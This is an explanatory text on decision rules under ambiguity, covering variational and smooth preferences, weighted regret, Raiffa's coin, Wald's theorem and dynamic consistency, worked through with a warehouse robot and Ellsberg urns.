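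Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, replace membership with a penalty c(P) on each distribution P. Under their rule, known as variational preferences, an act has the value

V(f) = min over all P of { E_P[u(f)] + c(P) }.

The penalty c makes a distribution less likely to attain the minimum. Maxmin is the special case in which c is 0 inside the credal set and infinite outside it.

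For the robot, suppose M1, M2 and their mixtures have no penalty, M3 has a penalty of c, and any mixture that includes M3 has a penalty of c times M3's weight. Each plan's value is then the lowest of its utility under M1, its utility under M2, and c plus its utility under M3. Bold is worth 0, Mixed is worth c − 5, capped at 30, and Safe is worth c − 10, capped at 40.

| Penalty on M3 | Bold | Mixed | Safe | Choice |
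| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0 | −2 | −7 | Bold |
| 20 | 0 | 15 | 10 | Mixed |
| 50 | 0 | 30 | 40 | Safe |

The robot chooses Bold if c is below 5, Mixed if it is between 5 and 40, and Safe if it is above 40. The penalty is in units of utility, so these thresholds depend on how much is at stake. If all the utilities were ten times as large, the thresholds would be 50 and 400. With a penalty of 45, the robot would choose Safe at the original stakes and Bold at the higher ones.

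### Penalties based on a best guess

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent use a specific penalty. Their agent has a best guess q but does not fully trust it, and penalises every other distribution in proportion to its relative entropy, a measure of how far it is from q:

c(P) = θ × R(P‖q), where R(P‖q) = Σ P(s) log(P(s)/q(s)).

A larger θ means more trust in q. Strzalecki (2008), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, gives the axioms behind this rule and uses a known formula for the minimum:

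V(f) = −θ log Σ q(s) exp(−u(f(s))/θ).

With θ = 10 and the rest of the probability divided equally between M1 and M2, the plans have the following values.

| Probability of M3 under q | Bold | Mixed | Safe | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 38.6 | Safe |
| 0.01 | 6.8 | 31.8 | 30.9 | Mixed |
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 1.8 | −3.1 | Bold |

The influence of M3 now depends on its probability. But the formula ranks acts exactly as expected utility does with the single prior q and the transformed utility −exp(−u/θ). Strzalecki points out that in Savage's setting, nobody could tell from an agent's choices whether it distrusted its model or was more averse to risk. Telling the two apart requires a richer setting, such as one that includes lotteries with known odds.

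Hansen and Sargent also study a version with a hard limit, in which the agent takes the worst case over all distributions within a fixed relative entropy of q. This is ordinary maxmin, and the designers must choose the limit.

A best guess can also be a set of models. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020) considers agents who have several models and fear that none of them is correct. As Formenti describes the rule, the agent also considers distributions outside the set but penalises them for their distance from its models. This protects against some omissions, though the agent still has to choose how fast the penalty grows with distance.

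### Probabilities over models

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, give each model m a probability μ(m) and value an act at

V(f) = Σ μ(m) φ(E_m[u(f)]).

If φ is a straight line, this is expected utility. If φ is concave, so that it flattens as expected utility rises, the agent dislikes acts whose expected utility varies from model to model. One common form is φ(x) = −exp(−αx)/α, where a larger α means more aversion to ambiguity.

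Each of the robot's models determines the outcome of every plan, so with α = 0.1 this rule leads to the same choices as the entropy penalty with θ = 10. With α = 2, the robot chooses Bold even if M3 has a probability of only 0.001. Klibanoff and colleagues describe maxmin as the extreme case of infinite ambiguity aversion, in which any model with a positive probability can determine the robot's choice.

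The smooth rule's main attraction is that μ represents the agent's beliefs and φ its attitude to ambiguity, whereas the credal set in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory mixes the two. Hill asks why an agent that can put precise probabilities on its models does not simply average them and maximise expected utility. Marinacci's answer is that someone may reasonably be more averse to ignorance about a mechanism than to randomness within it. Hill replies with an example of two groups of experts who are both ignorant about a mechanism and report the same μ. One group is confident in μ, while the other gave it only when pressed for a number. The smooth rule must treat the two reports alike, even though this kind of difference makes people cautious.

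### Confidence that depends on the stakes

Hill's own rule uses several nested sets of distributions. The smallest set contains the distributions that fit all the agent's opinions, including tentative ones. Distributions in the larger sets have to fit only the opinions the agent holds with more confidence. The agent picks a set according to how much is at stake and then applies maxmin or another rule to it.

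*Confidence and decision* (Hill 2013) illustrates this with an urn of a million balls. A governor knows for certain that at most 10,000 are red, and advisers estimate that at most ten are.

| Bet | Blue | Red | Lowest value if up to 10,000 are red | Lowest value if up to 10 are red |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large | $10 million | −$1 billion | −$100,000 | $9,989,900 |
| Small | $10,000 | −$1 million | −$100 | $9,989.90 |

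The small bet is the large one divided by a thousand, so a maxmin agent with a fixed set of models must accept both or reject both. The governor might sensibly trust the advisers on the small bet but not on the large one, and Hill's rule allows this.

Nested sets of this kind already exist in some fields. Hill (2025), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making*, cites a climate assessment of how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The best estimate is 3°C, the likely range is 2.5 to 4°C, and the wider limits are 1.5 and 5°C. In Hill's scheme, experts would supply the sets and policymakers would decide how much confidence each decision requires.

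The rule excludes M3 from the set used for routine deliveries. But if the stakes were high enough to require a set that includes certainty of M3, a robot using maxmin would choose Bold again, so greater caution about models would lead it to take the riskiest crossing.

### Weighted regret

Halpern and Leung also weight the distributions in the set, but they apply the weights to regret. Each weight is between 0 and 1, and at least one is 1. The agent multiplies a plan's expected regret under each distribution by that distribution's weight, and picks the plan whose largest weighted regret is smallest. In the example with M4, if M1 and M2 keep a weight of 1, the robot chooses Mixed when M4's weight is below 0.4. Mixed ties with Bold between 0.4 and 0.6, and the robot switches to Safe above 0.6.

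The weights also let the agent learn which distributions predict badly. After an observation, the agent multiplies each weight by the probability that its distribution gave to the observation, then rescales all the weights so that the highest is 1. Suppose a passer-by tells the delivery robot that the first 100 of its 1,000 cupcakes are intact. This has a probability of 0.9 if one cupcake is broken and about 0.35 if ten are, so the weight of the hypothesis that ten are broken falls from 1 to about 0.39.

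The largest weighted regret of carrying on falls from 10,000 to about 3,900, while that of stopping to count stays at 4,999, so the robot carries on. If it had only updated each distribution by Bayes' rule, both hypotheses would have kept their full weight and it would still stop to count. Halpern and Leung warn that reweighting the hypotheses in this way makes sense only if the same distribution generates all the observations.

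### Whether the prior comes back

All these repairs require somebody to judge how seriously to take M3, a judgment that critics said the bare set lacked. The entropy penalty and the smooth rule bring back a probability distribution. Halpern and Leung's weights are close to a probability distribution, since for a finite set the agent could rescale them to add up to 1. But they can all equal 1 even for an infinite list of hypotheses, which probabilities cannot do, and the agent uses them to compare regrets rather than to take an average.

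The variational penalty is not a probability, and Hill argues that it mixes belief with attitude, much as the maxmin set does. Hill's nested sets are furthest from a prior, because experts only have to rank their judgements by confidence.

A rough judgement of M3's plausibility can be enough, because any penalty above 40 leads the robot to Safe. Designers who consider M3 far-fetched don't need to decide whether its probability is one in a thousand or one in a million. An agent that maximises expected utility can tolerate similar imprecision about M3, but it also needs a value for p, which the evidence about the tyres may not supply. The graded rules that don't need a full prior let designers dismiss M3 without deciding between M1 and M2.

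## The charge that ambiguity aversion is irrational

Some critics of maxmin argue that judging plans by their worst case is irrational no matter which models the agent considers. They try to show that the agent's choices defeat its own aims, so their arguments don't need evidence about wet floors or urns.

### Two bets that cannot lose together

*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) describes two bets on a claim H, such as that it will rain tomorrow. The last column below gives each bet's maxmin value for an agent whose probabilities for H range from 0.1 to 0.8.

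| Bet | If H is true | If H is false | Expected value | Lowest expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | −10 | 15 | 15 − 25P(H) | −5 |
| B | 15 | −10 | 25P(H) − 10 | −7.5 |
| Both | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Someone offers the agent bet A and, immediately afterwards, bet B. The agent knows in advance that both are coming, cares only about money (with utility proportional to it) and learns nothing about H in between. Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational agent in this position accepts at least one bet, because refusing both leaves it 5 worse off than accepting both, whether or not it rains. An agent with a single probability for H always accepts at least one, because A is worth taking if P(H) is below 0.6, B is worth taking if P(H) is above 0.4, and every probability is either below 0.6 or above 0.4.

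Elga's other premise is that no acceptable rule for imprecise probabilities guarantees that an agent will take at least one of the bets. An agent that applied maxmin to each bet separately would refuse A and then refuse B. Elga considers several ways to prevent this and rejects them all.

- The agent could bet as if P(H) were 0.45, the middle of its range. It would then value a ticket that pays $100 if H is true at exactly $45. But if the evidence is too thin to support an exact probability, it is also too thin to support an exact price.
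- Refusing A could narrow the agent's range to between 0.6 and 0.8, so that B becomes attractive. But then people who put on a raincoat would have to become more confident that it will rain, although they have learned nothing about the weather.
- The agent could be under an obligation to take B once it has refused A, because it planned to or because refusing both is an irrational sequence. Elga asks us to compare someone who has refused A with someone who never had the chance to take it. For both of them, B has exactly the same consequences, and they care about nothing else, so rationality can't require different choices.

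Maxmin needs none of these repairs. An agent that already holds A will accept B, because this turns a position worth −5 into a sure gain of 5. An agent that has refused A will also refuse B, which is worth −7.5 by itself. The agent can foresee both choices when it decides about A, so it is choosing between 5 and 0, and it accepts A. It reaches the same result by comparing complete plans, which are worth 0 for neither bet, −5 for A alone, −7.5 for B alone and 5 for both. Elga acknowledges in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) that the rule "escapes the criticisms" in the original paper, and credits Teddy Seidenfeld, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich with the correction.

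This answer is also consistent with Elga's point about people who face the same consequences. The agent refuses B if it refused A or was never offered A. It accepts B only when it already holds A, and B then has a different effect on its final winnings. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, likewise argue against Elga that an agent with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

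### When the second bet is a surprise

If the agent doesn't know that B is coming, it refuses A and then refuses B too. Elga's premise assumes full notice, so it does not cover this case, and any agent can miss an opportunity by not knowing what comes next. But an agent with a single probability would have taken at least one of the bets even without notice.

The difference arises because maxmin values, unlike expected values, do not add up. A is worth −5 alone and B is worth −7.5 alone, but together they are worth 5. An expected utility maximiser whose utility is proportional to money can judge each bet by itself, whereas a maxmin agent has to consider what else it holds and what it is likely to be offered. Suppose it thinks B will be offered after A with probability q, whether or not H is true. The lowest expected value of taking A, and then B if it is offered, is 5q − 5(1 − q), or 10q −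 5, so the agent takes A if q is above 0.5. If q could be anything from 0 to 1, the lowest expected value is −5 and the agent refuses A.

A planner that scores complete sequences of actions avoids turning down sure gains within each sequence. It can still turn them down if its designers give it related tasks one at a time.

### Caution about some uncertainties and not others

In *Knightian uncertainty*, the AI researcher Nate Soares (2014) makes a broader case against maxmin, starting from bets much like Elga's. A coin lands heads with a probability somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Two bets cost 50 cents each, and one pays $1.10 on heads while the other pays $1.10 on tails. A maxmin agent takes both together for a sure profit of 10 cents. If it can have only one, it refuses, because the expected value of either bet could be as low as −6 cents. Someone who treats the coin as fair takes the single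 bet and expects to make 5 cents, so Soares asks the maxmin agent, "Why ain't you rich?"

This question has less force than it seems to. An agent that bets on heads every time makes money on average only if the probability of heads is above about 0.455, and the evidence allows for a lower probability.

Soares's next example has two boxes, each with two drawers. The player chooses a drawer without knowing which box it will come from.

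| Drawer | Box 1 | Box 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,300 (average $3) | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,500 (average $5) |
| B | $2 for certain | $10 for certain |

If a maxmin player has no probability for the box, and dollars measure utility, the player chooses drawer A, because its lowest expected value is $3 and drawer B's is $2. This supposedly cautious player therefore loses $1,000 in 99 cases out of 100. Soares objects that maxmin players are too defensive about one kind of uncertainty and as willing to gamble on the rest as expected utility maximizers are.

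The example is less damaging if we remember that dollars are not utilities. If losing $1,000 is as painful as most people find it, the utilities should reflect this, and then maxmin selects drawer B. If the numbers really are utilities, an expected utility maximiser who is more than five-sixths sure of box 1 also picks drawer A. (Minimax regret picks drawer B on the original numbers, since A can fall short by $5 and B only by $1.)

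It is harder to explain why the agent should be cautious about the box but not about the lottery inside the drawer. One commenter on Soares's essay similarly asks why the agent should assume the worst about the coin's unknown bias but not about the side it lands on. An agent that assumed the worst about both would refuse even the smallest risk of loss. The same difficulty arose with the warehouse robot and the forklifts. Soares thinks it has no solution, because both kinds of uncertainty are just gaps in the agent's knowledge.

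An agent may be able to prove that a plan's expected utility lies between two bounds but lack the computing power to work it out exactly. Another commenter suggests using worst-case reasoning only for the gap between these bounds, but doubts that such gaps explain much of people's actual dislike of ambiguity.

Soares thinks caution belongs in the utilities instead. In one example, a player chooses between a sure $100 and a gamble that pays $101 unless a thousand-sided die shows 1, in which case the player loses $898. The gamble averages a tenth of a cent more, but Soares would refuse it, because losing $898 hurts more than the extra dollar helps. If the numbers were utilities instead of dollars, Soares would accept, since utilities already include the pain of losing. This explains risk aversion well, but no choice of utilities explains Ellsberg's pattern. Soares regards any remaining aversion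 as a bias, but whether it is one is the point in dispute.

Some of what looks like ambiguity aversion may be ordinary risk aversion. Soares discusses a tennis match in which one player is far better than the other, but the bettor has no idea which. A commenter imagines the same players meeting five times, with all the bets placed in advance. If the players were evenly matched, someone who backed the same player every time would lose all five bets about 3% of the time. In the lopsided match, the same bettor loses nearly everything half the time. Both sets of bets have the same expected value, so a risk-averse person who assigns a single probability to each outcome has good reason to prefer the even match. Other commenters point out that people who offer bets often know something the bettor doesn't, which gives even someone who doesn't mind ambiguity a reason to refuse.

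### Raiffa's coin

Howard Raiffa replied to Ellsberg in 1961 that a person who dislikes unknown odds can get rid of them by tossing a coin. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, use a version with two urns. One holds 49 white balls and 51 red ones, and the other holds 100 balls that are green or yellow in an unknown proportion. The player can bet on white, green or yellow.

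A bet on white wins with probability 0.49. Suppose the player instead tosses a fair coin, and bets on green if it lands heads and yellow if it lands tails. If g is the share of green balls, the chance of winning is

½g + ½(1 − g) = ½

whatever the urn contains. This beats white for every possible urn, so even a maxmin player who can use the coin should not bet on white. The coin also helps with another of Soares's cases. If a bookmaker offers odds of a billion to one on either player in the lopsided match, a maxmin agent that considers every probability from 0 to 1 refuses, since either player might be certain to lose. By tossing a coin to choose the player, it gets an even chance of winning and can accept.

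The calculation works out the average over the coin first and then looks for the worst urn. A maxmin player who evaluates the bet after seeing the coin does this in the opposite order. After heads the player holds a bet on green, which might have no chance of winning, and after tails the same is true of yellow. The two orders give different answers:

min over g of [½g + ½(1 − g)] = ½

½ × (min over g of g) + ½ × (min over g of (1 − g)) = 0.

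Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, call a coin toss after the ball is drawn "ex post" randomisation and a toss before it "ex ante" randomisation. If the ball is drawn first, the player has an even chance of the prize after either colour, so the coin evens out the results across the states. Gilboa and Schmeidler's uncertainty aversion axiom describes a preference for this kind of hedge. If the coin is tossed first, the player always ends up with an ambiguous bet. Akita and Nakamura think such a toss can make things worse. For example, tossing a coin between a bet on the temperature in Athens and a bet on the temperature in Beijing gives someone two unfamiliar climates to worry about instead of one.

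### Why the order could matter

The order in which the player sees the coin and the ball can affect whether they get an opportunity to reconsider, though it may seem irrational to care about the order when the overall chance of winning is one half either way. If the player sees the coin land heads before seeing the ball, the bet on green looks worse than the bet on white, and the player will want to switch or toss again. Kuzmics and colleagues point out that a player could keep tossing forever, or give up and bet on white. If the ball is already on the table when the coin lands, no ambiguity is left to reconsider.

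An agent can avoid this conflict in two ways. The first is to place no value on a coin tossed before the urn is resolved. Kelsey, Grant and Eichberger (2015), in *Randomization and dynamic consistency*, describe dynamically consistent agents this way, though such agents may still value a coin tossed afterwards. The second is to value the coin and then stick to the result. Bade (2016) shows that agents who follow through on every plan that was optimal at the start, including plans that use lotteries, behave exactly like agents with a single probability distribution.

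The order may also matter because of when the urn is filled. In *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion* (Ke and Zhang, 2020), the agent thinks some of the facts behind the unknown probabilities are settled before it acts and others afterwards. A toss removes the ambiguity completely if everything is settled beforehand, but gives no protection if everything is settled afterwards, because the worst case can then be different after heads and after tails. Raiffa's argument is therefore strongest when the urn is filled before the agent acts.

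A commenter on Soares's essay gives a case where reconsidering is likely to do harm. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. A player wins $100 if a coin lands heads and the ball drawn is black, or if it lands tails and the ball is yellow. The chance of winning is one third whatever the mix of black and yellow. The coin lands tails, and a casino employee offers to let the player win on red instead. Under maxmin the offer looks attractive, because red has a known one-third chance and there might be no yellow balls. But an employee who knows the urn's contents would be most likely to make this offer if it held a lot of yellow balls. A suspicious player should refuse, so suspicion and ambiguity aversion lead to opposite choices here.

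### Whether people accept the coin

Kuzmics and colleagues tested whether people find Raiffa's argument persuasive. Each of 364 students made a single bet for $10. Some could choose the coin as a fourth option, and a fellow student would toss it after drawing the balls, so nobody could back out. Some also watched two short videos. One explained that the coin gives an even chance whichever ball is drawn, and the other explained that the odds are unknown again once the coin has landed.

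| Options | Bet on white, no videos | Bet on white, both videos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White, green or yellow | 45% | 58% |
| White, green, yellow or the coin | 37% | 23% |

The videos seem to have made white more popular when the coin was not available and less popular when it was. Either change alone could be due to chance (p = 0.14 and p = 0.057), but the gap between the 58% who chose white without the coin and the 23% who chose it with the coin almost certainly is not. Kuzmics and colleagues conclude that many people, after some thought, would like to commit themselves to a lottery but cannot do it to their own satisfaction. The choice made by the 23% is harder to defend, since no standard theory of ambiguity aversion recommends white when the coin is available.

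Experimenters often ask several questions and then pay for one picked at random, and this random selection may accidentally serve as such a coin. In the three-colour problem, someone who chooses f1 and f4 wins exactly one of the two bets whatever the colour of the ball, and so has an even chance of the prize. Choosing f2 and f3 has the same effect. A maxmin subject who treats the two questions as a single problem is therefore indifferent between Ellsberg's pattern and its opposite, and may not look ambiguity-averse. *Randomize at your own Risk* (Baillon 2022) found that about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects combined their choices in this way.

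### Wald's complete class theorem

Raiffa's coin illustrates a general result that dates back to Abraham Wald's 1947 complete class theorem. *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (Greinecker and Kuzmics, 2022) uses a version by the economist David Pearce. If there are finitely many states and options, any choice that does not maximise expected utility under any probability distribution is strictly dominated by a lottery over the available options, meaning that the lottery has a higher expected utility in every state. The bet on white is such a choice. Whatever the share of green balls, either green or yellow has at least an even chance, and the coin beats white whichever ball comes out.

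For maxmin there is a more specific result, which John von Neumann first proved for games. Let π stand for any lottery over the available plans, including the lotteries that give one plan for certain. The minimax equality is

max over π of min over P in C of E_P[u(π)] = min over P in C of max over π of E_P[u(π)].

The left side is the highest expected utility the agent can guarantee, and the right side is the best achievable expected utility under a least favourable prior. The left side is never greater than the right, because no plan does better under a given prior than the best plan for that prior. The two sides are equal if there are finitely many states and plans, the agent can use any lottery over the plans, and C is closed and convex. With infinitely many plans or states, equality needs further conditions on continuity and on the sets involved.

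Let v be the common value, π* a maxmin plan and P* a least favourable prior.

1. π* has an expected utility of at least v under every distribution in C, including P*.
2. No plan has an expected utility above v under P*.
3. So π* has an expected utility of exactly v under P*, and no other plan does better there.

The maxmin plan therefore also maximises expected utility for an agent whose only probability distribution is P*.

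When the warehouse robot has three plans and p can be anything from 0 to 1, the best achievable expected utility is 40 if p is at most 0.25, and higher otherwise. Every p up to 0.25 is therefore a least favourable prior, and Safe is a best plan at each of them. No lottery over the plans guarantees more than 40, because any lottery that might select Bold or Mixed is worth less than 40 on a slippery floor.

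Adding Slide, which is worth 0 if the floor grips and 100 if it is slippery, changes this.

| Menu | Maxmin without lotteries | Maxmin with lotteries | Least favourable p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bold, Mixed, Safe | Safe, worth 40 | Safe, worth 40 | any value up to 0.25 |
| Bold, Mixed, Safe, Slide | Safe, worth 40 | an even chance of Bold and Slide, worth 50 | 0.5 |

On the larger menu, Safe, like the bet on white, isn't the best plan for any value of p, so Levi's rule eliminates it. A robot that can't draw lots still chooses Safe, so the condition about lotteries is essential.

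A new plan also moved the least favourable prior from at most 0.25 to 0.5, although nobody learned anything about the floor. The same happens in the three-colour urn, where 40 of the 120 balls are black and P(red) can be anything from 0 to 2/3. When the agent chooses between f1 (black) and f2 (red), every prior with P(red) up to 1/3 is least favourable, because the better bet then has only a one-third chance of winning. When it chooses between f3 (black or yellow) and f4 (red or yellow), the least favourable priors are those with P(red) of at least 1/3. Each of Ellsberg's choices fits some prior, but only P(red) = 1/3 fits both, and it would make the agent indifferent each time.

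### What the theorem leaves open

Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, concludes that an agent who follows Wald's approach always chooses as if maximising expected utility, even if the agent's preferences between acts do not fit that theory. This assumes the agent can randomise and commit to the result. The conclusion applies to most theories of ambiguity aversion, because they forbid choosing an option that another available option beats in every state.

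Sometimes the agent doesn't need a coin because variation in prices serves the same purpose. Greinecker and Kuzmics consider an asset that will be worth either 1 or −1. A maxmin trader who puts the probability of 1 between 1/4 and 3/4 neither buys nor sells at a known price between −1/2 and 1/2. But suppose the trader has to leave instructions before learning the price, and all prices between −1 and 1 are equally likely. Buying below 0 and selling above 0 then earns an average of 1/8 more than staying out of the market between −1/2 and 1/2, whatever the asset turns out to be worth, because the extra purchases and sales balance out and the trader buys low and sells high.

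Kuzmics's result doesn't show that the agent has a stable belief, because the implied prior can change with every menu unless the agent treats all its decisions as one large plan. The implied prior may also be one that nobody would hold, as when the far-fetched model M3 led the robot to act as if its gripper were very likely to fail. But the theorem does show that when lotteries are available, every maxmin choice is one that some expected utility maximiser could make. A critic therefore cannot call the choice itself incoherent and has to object to the prior or to the way it shifts.

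A planner may also fail to commit to the result of a lottery. A program can easily draw a random number, but many planners replan after every step. If the robot draws Bold and then re-evaluates its options under maxmin, Bold has a lowest value of 0 and Safe has 40, so it abandons Bold and loses the advantage of the lottery.

### Whether beliefs need reasons

All these objections concern whether an agent's choices are consistent with one another. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler argue that rationality also requires beliefs to have some justification. A designer who read a horoscope and became 90% sure that the tyres would grip could satisfy all of Savage's axioms. When the evidence supports no particular probability, an agent can obey the axioms only by adopting a belief it can't justify, and breaking an axiom may be more reasonable.

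Elga, who rejects this conclusion, gives an example of such evidence. A stranger takes a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then another tube of toothpaste. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems unfounded, and a better computer wouldn't help, because the evidence is too thin. Elga quotes several philosophers and statisticians who hold that a range of probabilities is the right response to such evidence, including Isaac Levi, who called a precise judgement in these cases "unwarranted and arbitrary".

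Bayesians, who think a rational agent has a single probability distribution, have several answers. Soares says that an agent eventually has to act, and that refusing a bet is itself an action with consequences. This is true, but maxmin agents act too, and needing a rule for choosing does not imply needing a single probability. Elga answers that rationality may permit several precise probabilities, so an agent that settles on 0.54 need not claim that the evidence forces everyone to do the same. But this does not give the agent a reason to prefer 0.54 to the other permissible values.

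A more substantial answer is that a single prior can represent how well supported a belief is. One of Soares's commenters cites the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who put a probability distribution over the probability itself. Take Camerer and Weber's two coins. The first was found fair over thousands of tosses, and the second was tossed only twice, landing heads once and tails once. If all biases were equally likely at the start, the probability of heads is now one half for both. One more head raises it to 3/5 for the second coin and barely changes it for the first. So a Bayesian can admit to knowing less about the second coin, and will learn about it faster, but still values a single bet on either coin equally. The two sides disagree about whether that is a fault.

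Bayesians can also demand the same justification for credal sets. With probabilities from 0.1 to 0.8, a maxmin agent pays up to exactly $10 for Elga's $100 ticket and sells one only for more than $80. If $45 was suspiciously precise, so are these two prices. Defenders can make the ends of the range vague, but then it no longer gives a definite maxmin value.

The most serious gap in the defence is that having imprecise beliefs does not by itself justify planning for the worst of them. Levi and Walley accept imprecise probabilities, but their decision rules often permit several plans where maxmin selects one. An agent with no good reason to think that p is 0.6 has no good reason to think it is 0.2 either, so it needs a further reason to choose the plan that is best at 0.2. One such reason would be that mistakes in one direction would do it much more harm than mistakes in the other.

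## The charge that new information reverses the plan

A maxmin agent can make a plan, receive news that the plan already allowed for, and then no longer want to follow it. Hill (2020), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, defends rules like maxmin but calls this kind of conflict probably the biggest conceptual obstacle to adopting them. Most real decisions are part of a sequence, so a rule that works only for single choices would be of little use.

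### News about the yellow balls

The three-colour urn holds 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in an unknown proportion. Suppose someone draws a ball and announces whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent receives 10. If it isn't, the agent chooses whether to bet on black or on red, and receives 10 if the colour is right. Planning to bet on black has the same outcomes as f3 (black or yellow), and planning to bet on red has the same outcomes as f4 (red or yellow).

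At the start, the red plan is therefore worth 20/3 and the black plan 10/3.

The agent learns that the ball is not yellow and applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in its set, a method called prior-by-prior updating. If the urn holds r red balls, the probability of black is now 40/(40 + r). This is 1/3 if the other 80 balls are all red and 1 if none of them is.

| Plan | Value at the start | Value after "not yellow" |
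| --- | --- | --- |
| Bet on black if the ball is not yellow | 10/3 | 10/3 |
| Bet on red if the ball is not yellow | 20/3 | 0 |

The agent planned to bet on red and now prefers black.

An agent with a single distribution P never changes its mind in this way. At the start, the expected utility of the red plan exceeds that of the black plan by 10 × (P(red) − P(black)). Learning that the ball isn't yellow divides this difference by the probability of "not yellow", so its sign stays the same. The same is true of each distribution in the maxmin agent's set, but the news changes which case is worst. Before the news, an urn with no red balls didn't hurt the red plan, because it would hold 80 yellow balls instead. Once the agent knows the ball isn't yellow, an urn with no red balls is the worst case for a bet on red.

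A different way of updating would not help. Suppose yellow pays 0 instead of 10. The two plans then have the same outcomes as f1 and f2, and the agent plans to bet on black. After learning "not yellow", it faces the same choice as when yellow pays 10. If it considers only what can still happen, it must bet on the same colour in both versions and so abandon its plan in one of them. Al-Najjar and Weinstein point out that this holds for any updating rule that depends only on the facts learned, and for any theory of ambiguity aversion that allows Ellsberg's choices.

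Whether the plan reverses depends on what the news is. Announcing whether the ball is black would cause no reversal, because it does not separate red from yellow.

### Paying for a choice and not using it

Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider three kinds of agent that might face this situation, and argue that each of them ends up doing something embarrassing.

A naive agent doesn't foresee that it will change its mind. Suppose it can have f3 for free, or pay a fee of 1 to choose between black and red after the announcement, with yellow still paying 10. It plans to bet on red, which is worth 20/3 − 1 = 17/3. Since f3 is worth only 10/3, it pays the fee. If the ball isn't yellow, the agent then bets on black.

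The agent therefore ends up with 9 if the ball is black or yellow and −1 if it is red. The free bet would have paid 10 and 0 respectively. The agent is worse off by 1 whichever ball comes out, and it would make the same mistake for any fee below 10/3.

### Preferring not to know

A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and picks the best plan that it will actually carry out. In the previous example, it would take f3 for free. But suppose it can choose a colour either before or after the announcement, at no cost, and yellow pays 10 whichever colour it chooses. If it chooses before, it can bet on red, which is worth 20/3. If it waits, it knows it will bet on black, which is worth only 10/3. The agent therefore prefers to choose before the announcement and would pay up to 10/3 to avoid hearing it first.

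Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare this agent to a statistician who chooses to ignore some of the available data. They find this especially strange in a theory of ambiguity, since people usually justify such theories by pointing to a lack of reliable information. One would expect an agent who lacks reliable information to value new information more.

In other situations, people can have good reasons to limit their own future choices. A player in a game may do it to influence an opponent, and a smoker may throw away a packet of cigarettes because no argument will remove the craving. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think neither reason applies here. The urn is not an opponent, though they accept that caution makes sense when someone can rig the odds. And the agent built its representation of uncertainty to help it think, so it can change that representation when it sees the consequences.

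### Letting a past cost decide

A resolute agent avoids both problems by making a plan and sticking to it. Suppose yellow pays nothing unless the agent first spends a nonrefundable amount S to raise the payment to 10. The agent then learns whether the ball is yellow and, if it isn't, bets on black or red.

Without the payment, the best plan is to bet on black, which is worth 10/3. With it, the best plan is to bet on red, which is worth 20/3 − S. The agent therefore pays if S is below 10/3.

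| Cost S | Best plan | Value | Result if the ball is not yellow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | Pay, then bet on red | 11/3 | 7 if red, −3 if black |
| 4 | Don't pay, then bet on black | 10/3 | 0 if red, 10 if black |

In both rows the agent has learned the same thing about the ball and gains 10 by naming the right colour. The only remaining difference is 3 units of money that it cannot recover. Yet the agent bets on red in one case and black in the other. Economics students learn to ignore sunk costs, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein think a rational agent should do the same.

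In *Two out of three ain't bad*, a reply to their paper, the economist Marciano Siniscalchi says he thinks the talk of sunk costs is misleading, because the cost affects only whether the agent pays. If S were 0 and we looked at each branch separately, the agent would still bet on red where yellow would have paid 10, and on black where yellow would have paid nothing. The correction is fair but doesn't make the behaviour much easier to defend, because the agent still lets a prize it can no longer win decide which colour to bet on. Siniscalchi also has doubts about agents of this kind. If they adjust their beliefs to fit the plan, the same news can leave them facing ambiguity in one problem and none in another, although most theorists think ambiguity depends on the agent's information.

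### Whether the choices survive reflection

Al-Najjar and Weinstein test a choice by asking whether the person still stands by it after reflection. They think this reflection should cover everything a preference implies, including what the person would do later and how that would change with the details of the problem. They argue that a theorist who calls Ellsberg's choices rational can't then set aside the consequences.

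Siniscalchi accepts the test and agrees that the naive agent fails it, since nobody should choose something that is worse in every state. He does not extend this criticism to the other two agents. He thinks theorists should let people reflect for as long as they like and then study whatever preferences remain. If someone has thought carefully about the reversal and still has both preferences, a critic who calls them irrational for being inconsistent over time has assumed what needed proving.

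This reply limits what the test can show, but it also makes the answer depend on what people do after thinking about such sequences. Neither side offers evidence about that, and the experiments in which people read arguments for and against the sure-thing principle asked them about single choices. Siniscalchi ends by suggesting that new experiments on sequences would be more useful than further debate about principles. Such experiments would be less help to designers deciding what to build. A program can't be embarrassed, so its designers have to decide which of the three results they are willing to accept.

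### Two out of three

Siniscalchi traces the dispute to a well-known result. A theory of choice can have any two of the following properties, but not all three.

- It allows every attitude to ambiguity, including Ellsberg's choices.
- It satisfies consequentialism, which means that a later choice depends only on what can still happen.
- It satisfies dynamic consistency, which means that a plan judged best at the start is still judged best when its later steps arrive.

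The urn is enough to show why.

1. By dynamic consistency, the agent prefers f4 to f3 at the start exactly when it prefers red to black after "not yellow" in the version where yellow would have paid 10.
2. By dynamic consistency again, it prefers f2 to f1 exactly when it prefers red to black after "not yellow" in the version where yellow would have paid 0.
3. By consequentialism, its preference between red and black after "not yellow" is the same in both versions.
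4. So it prefers f4 to f3 exactly when it prefers f2 to f1.

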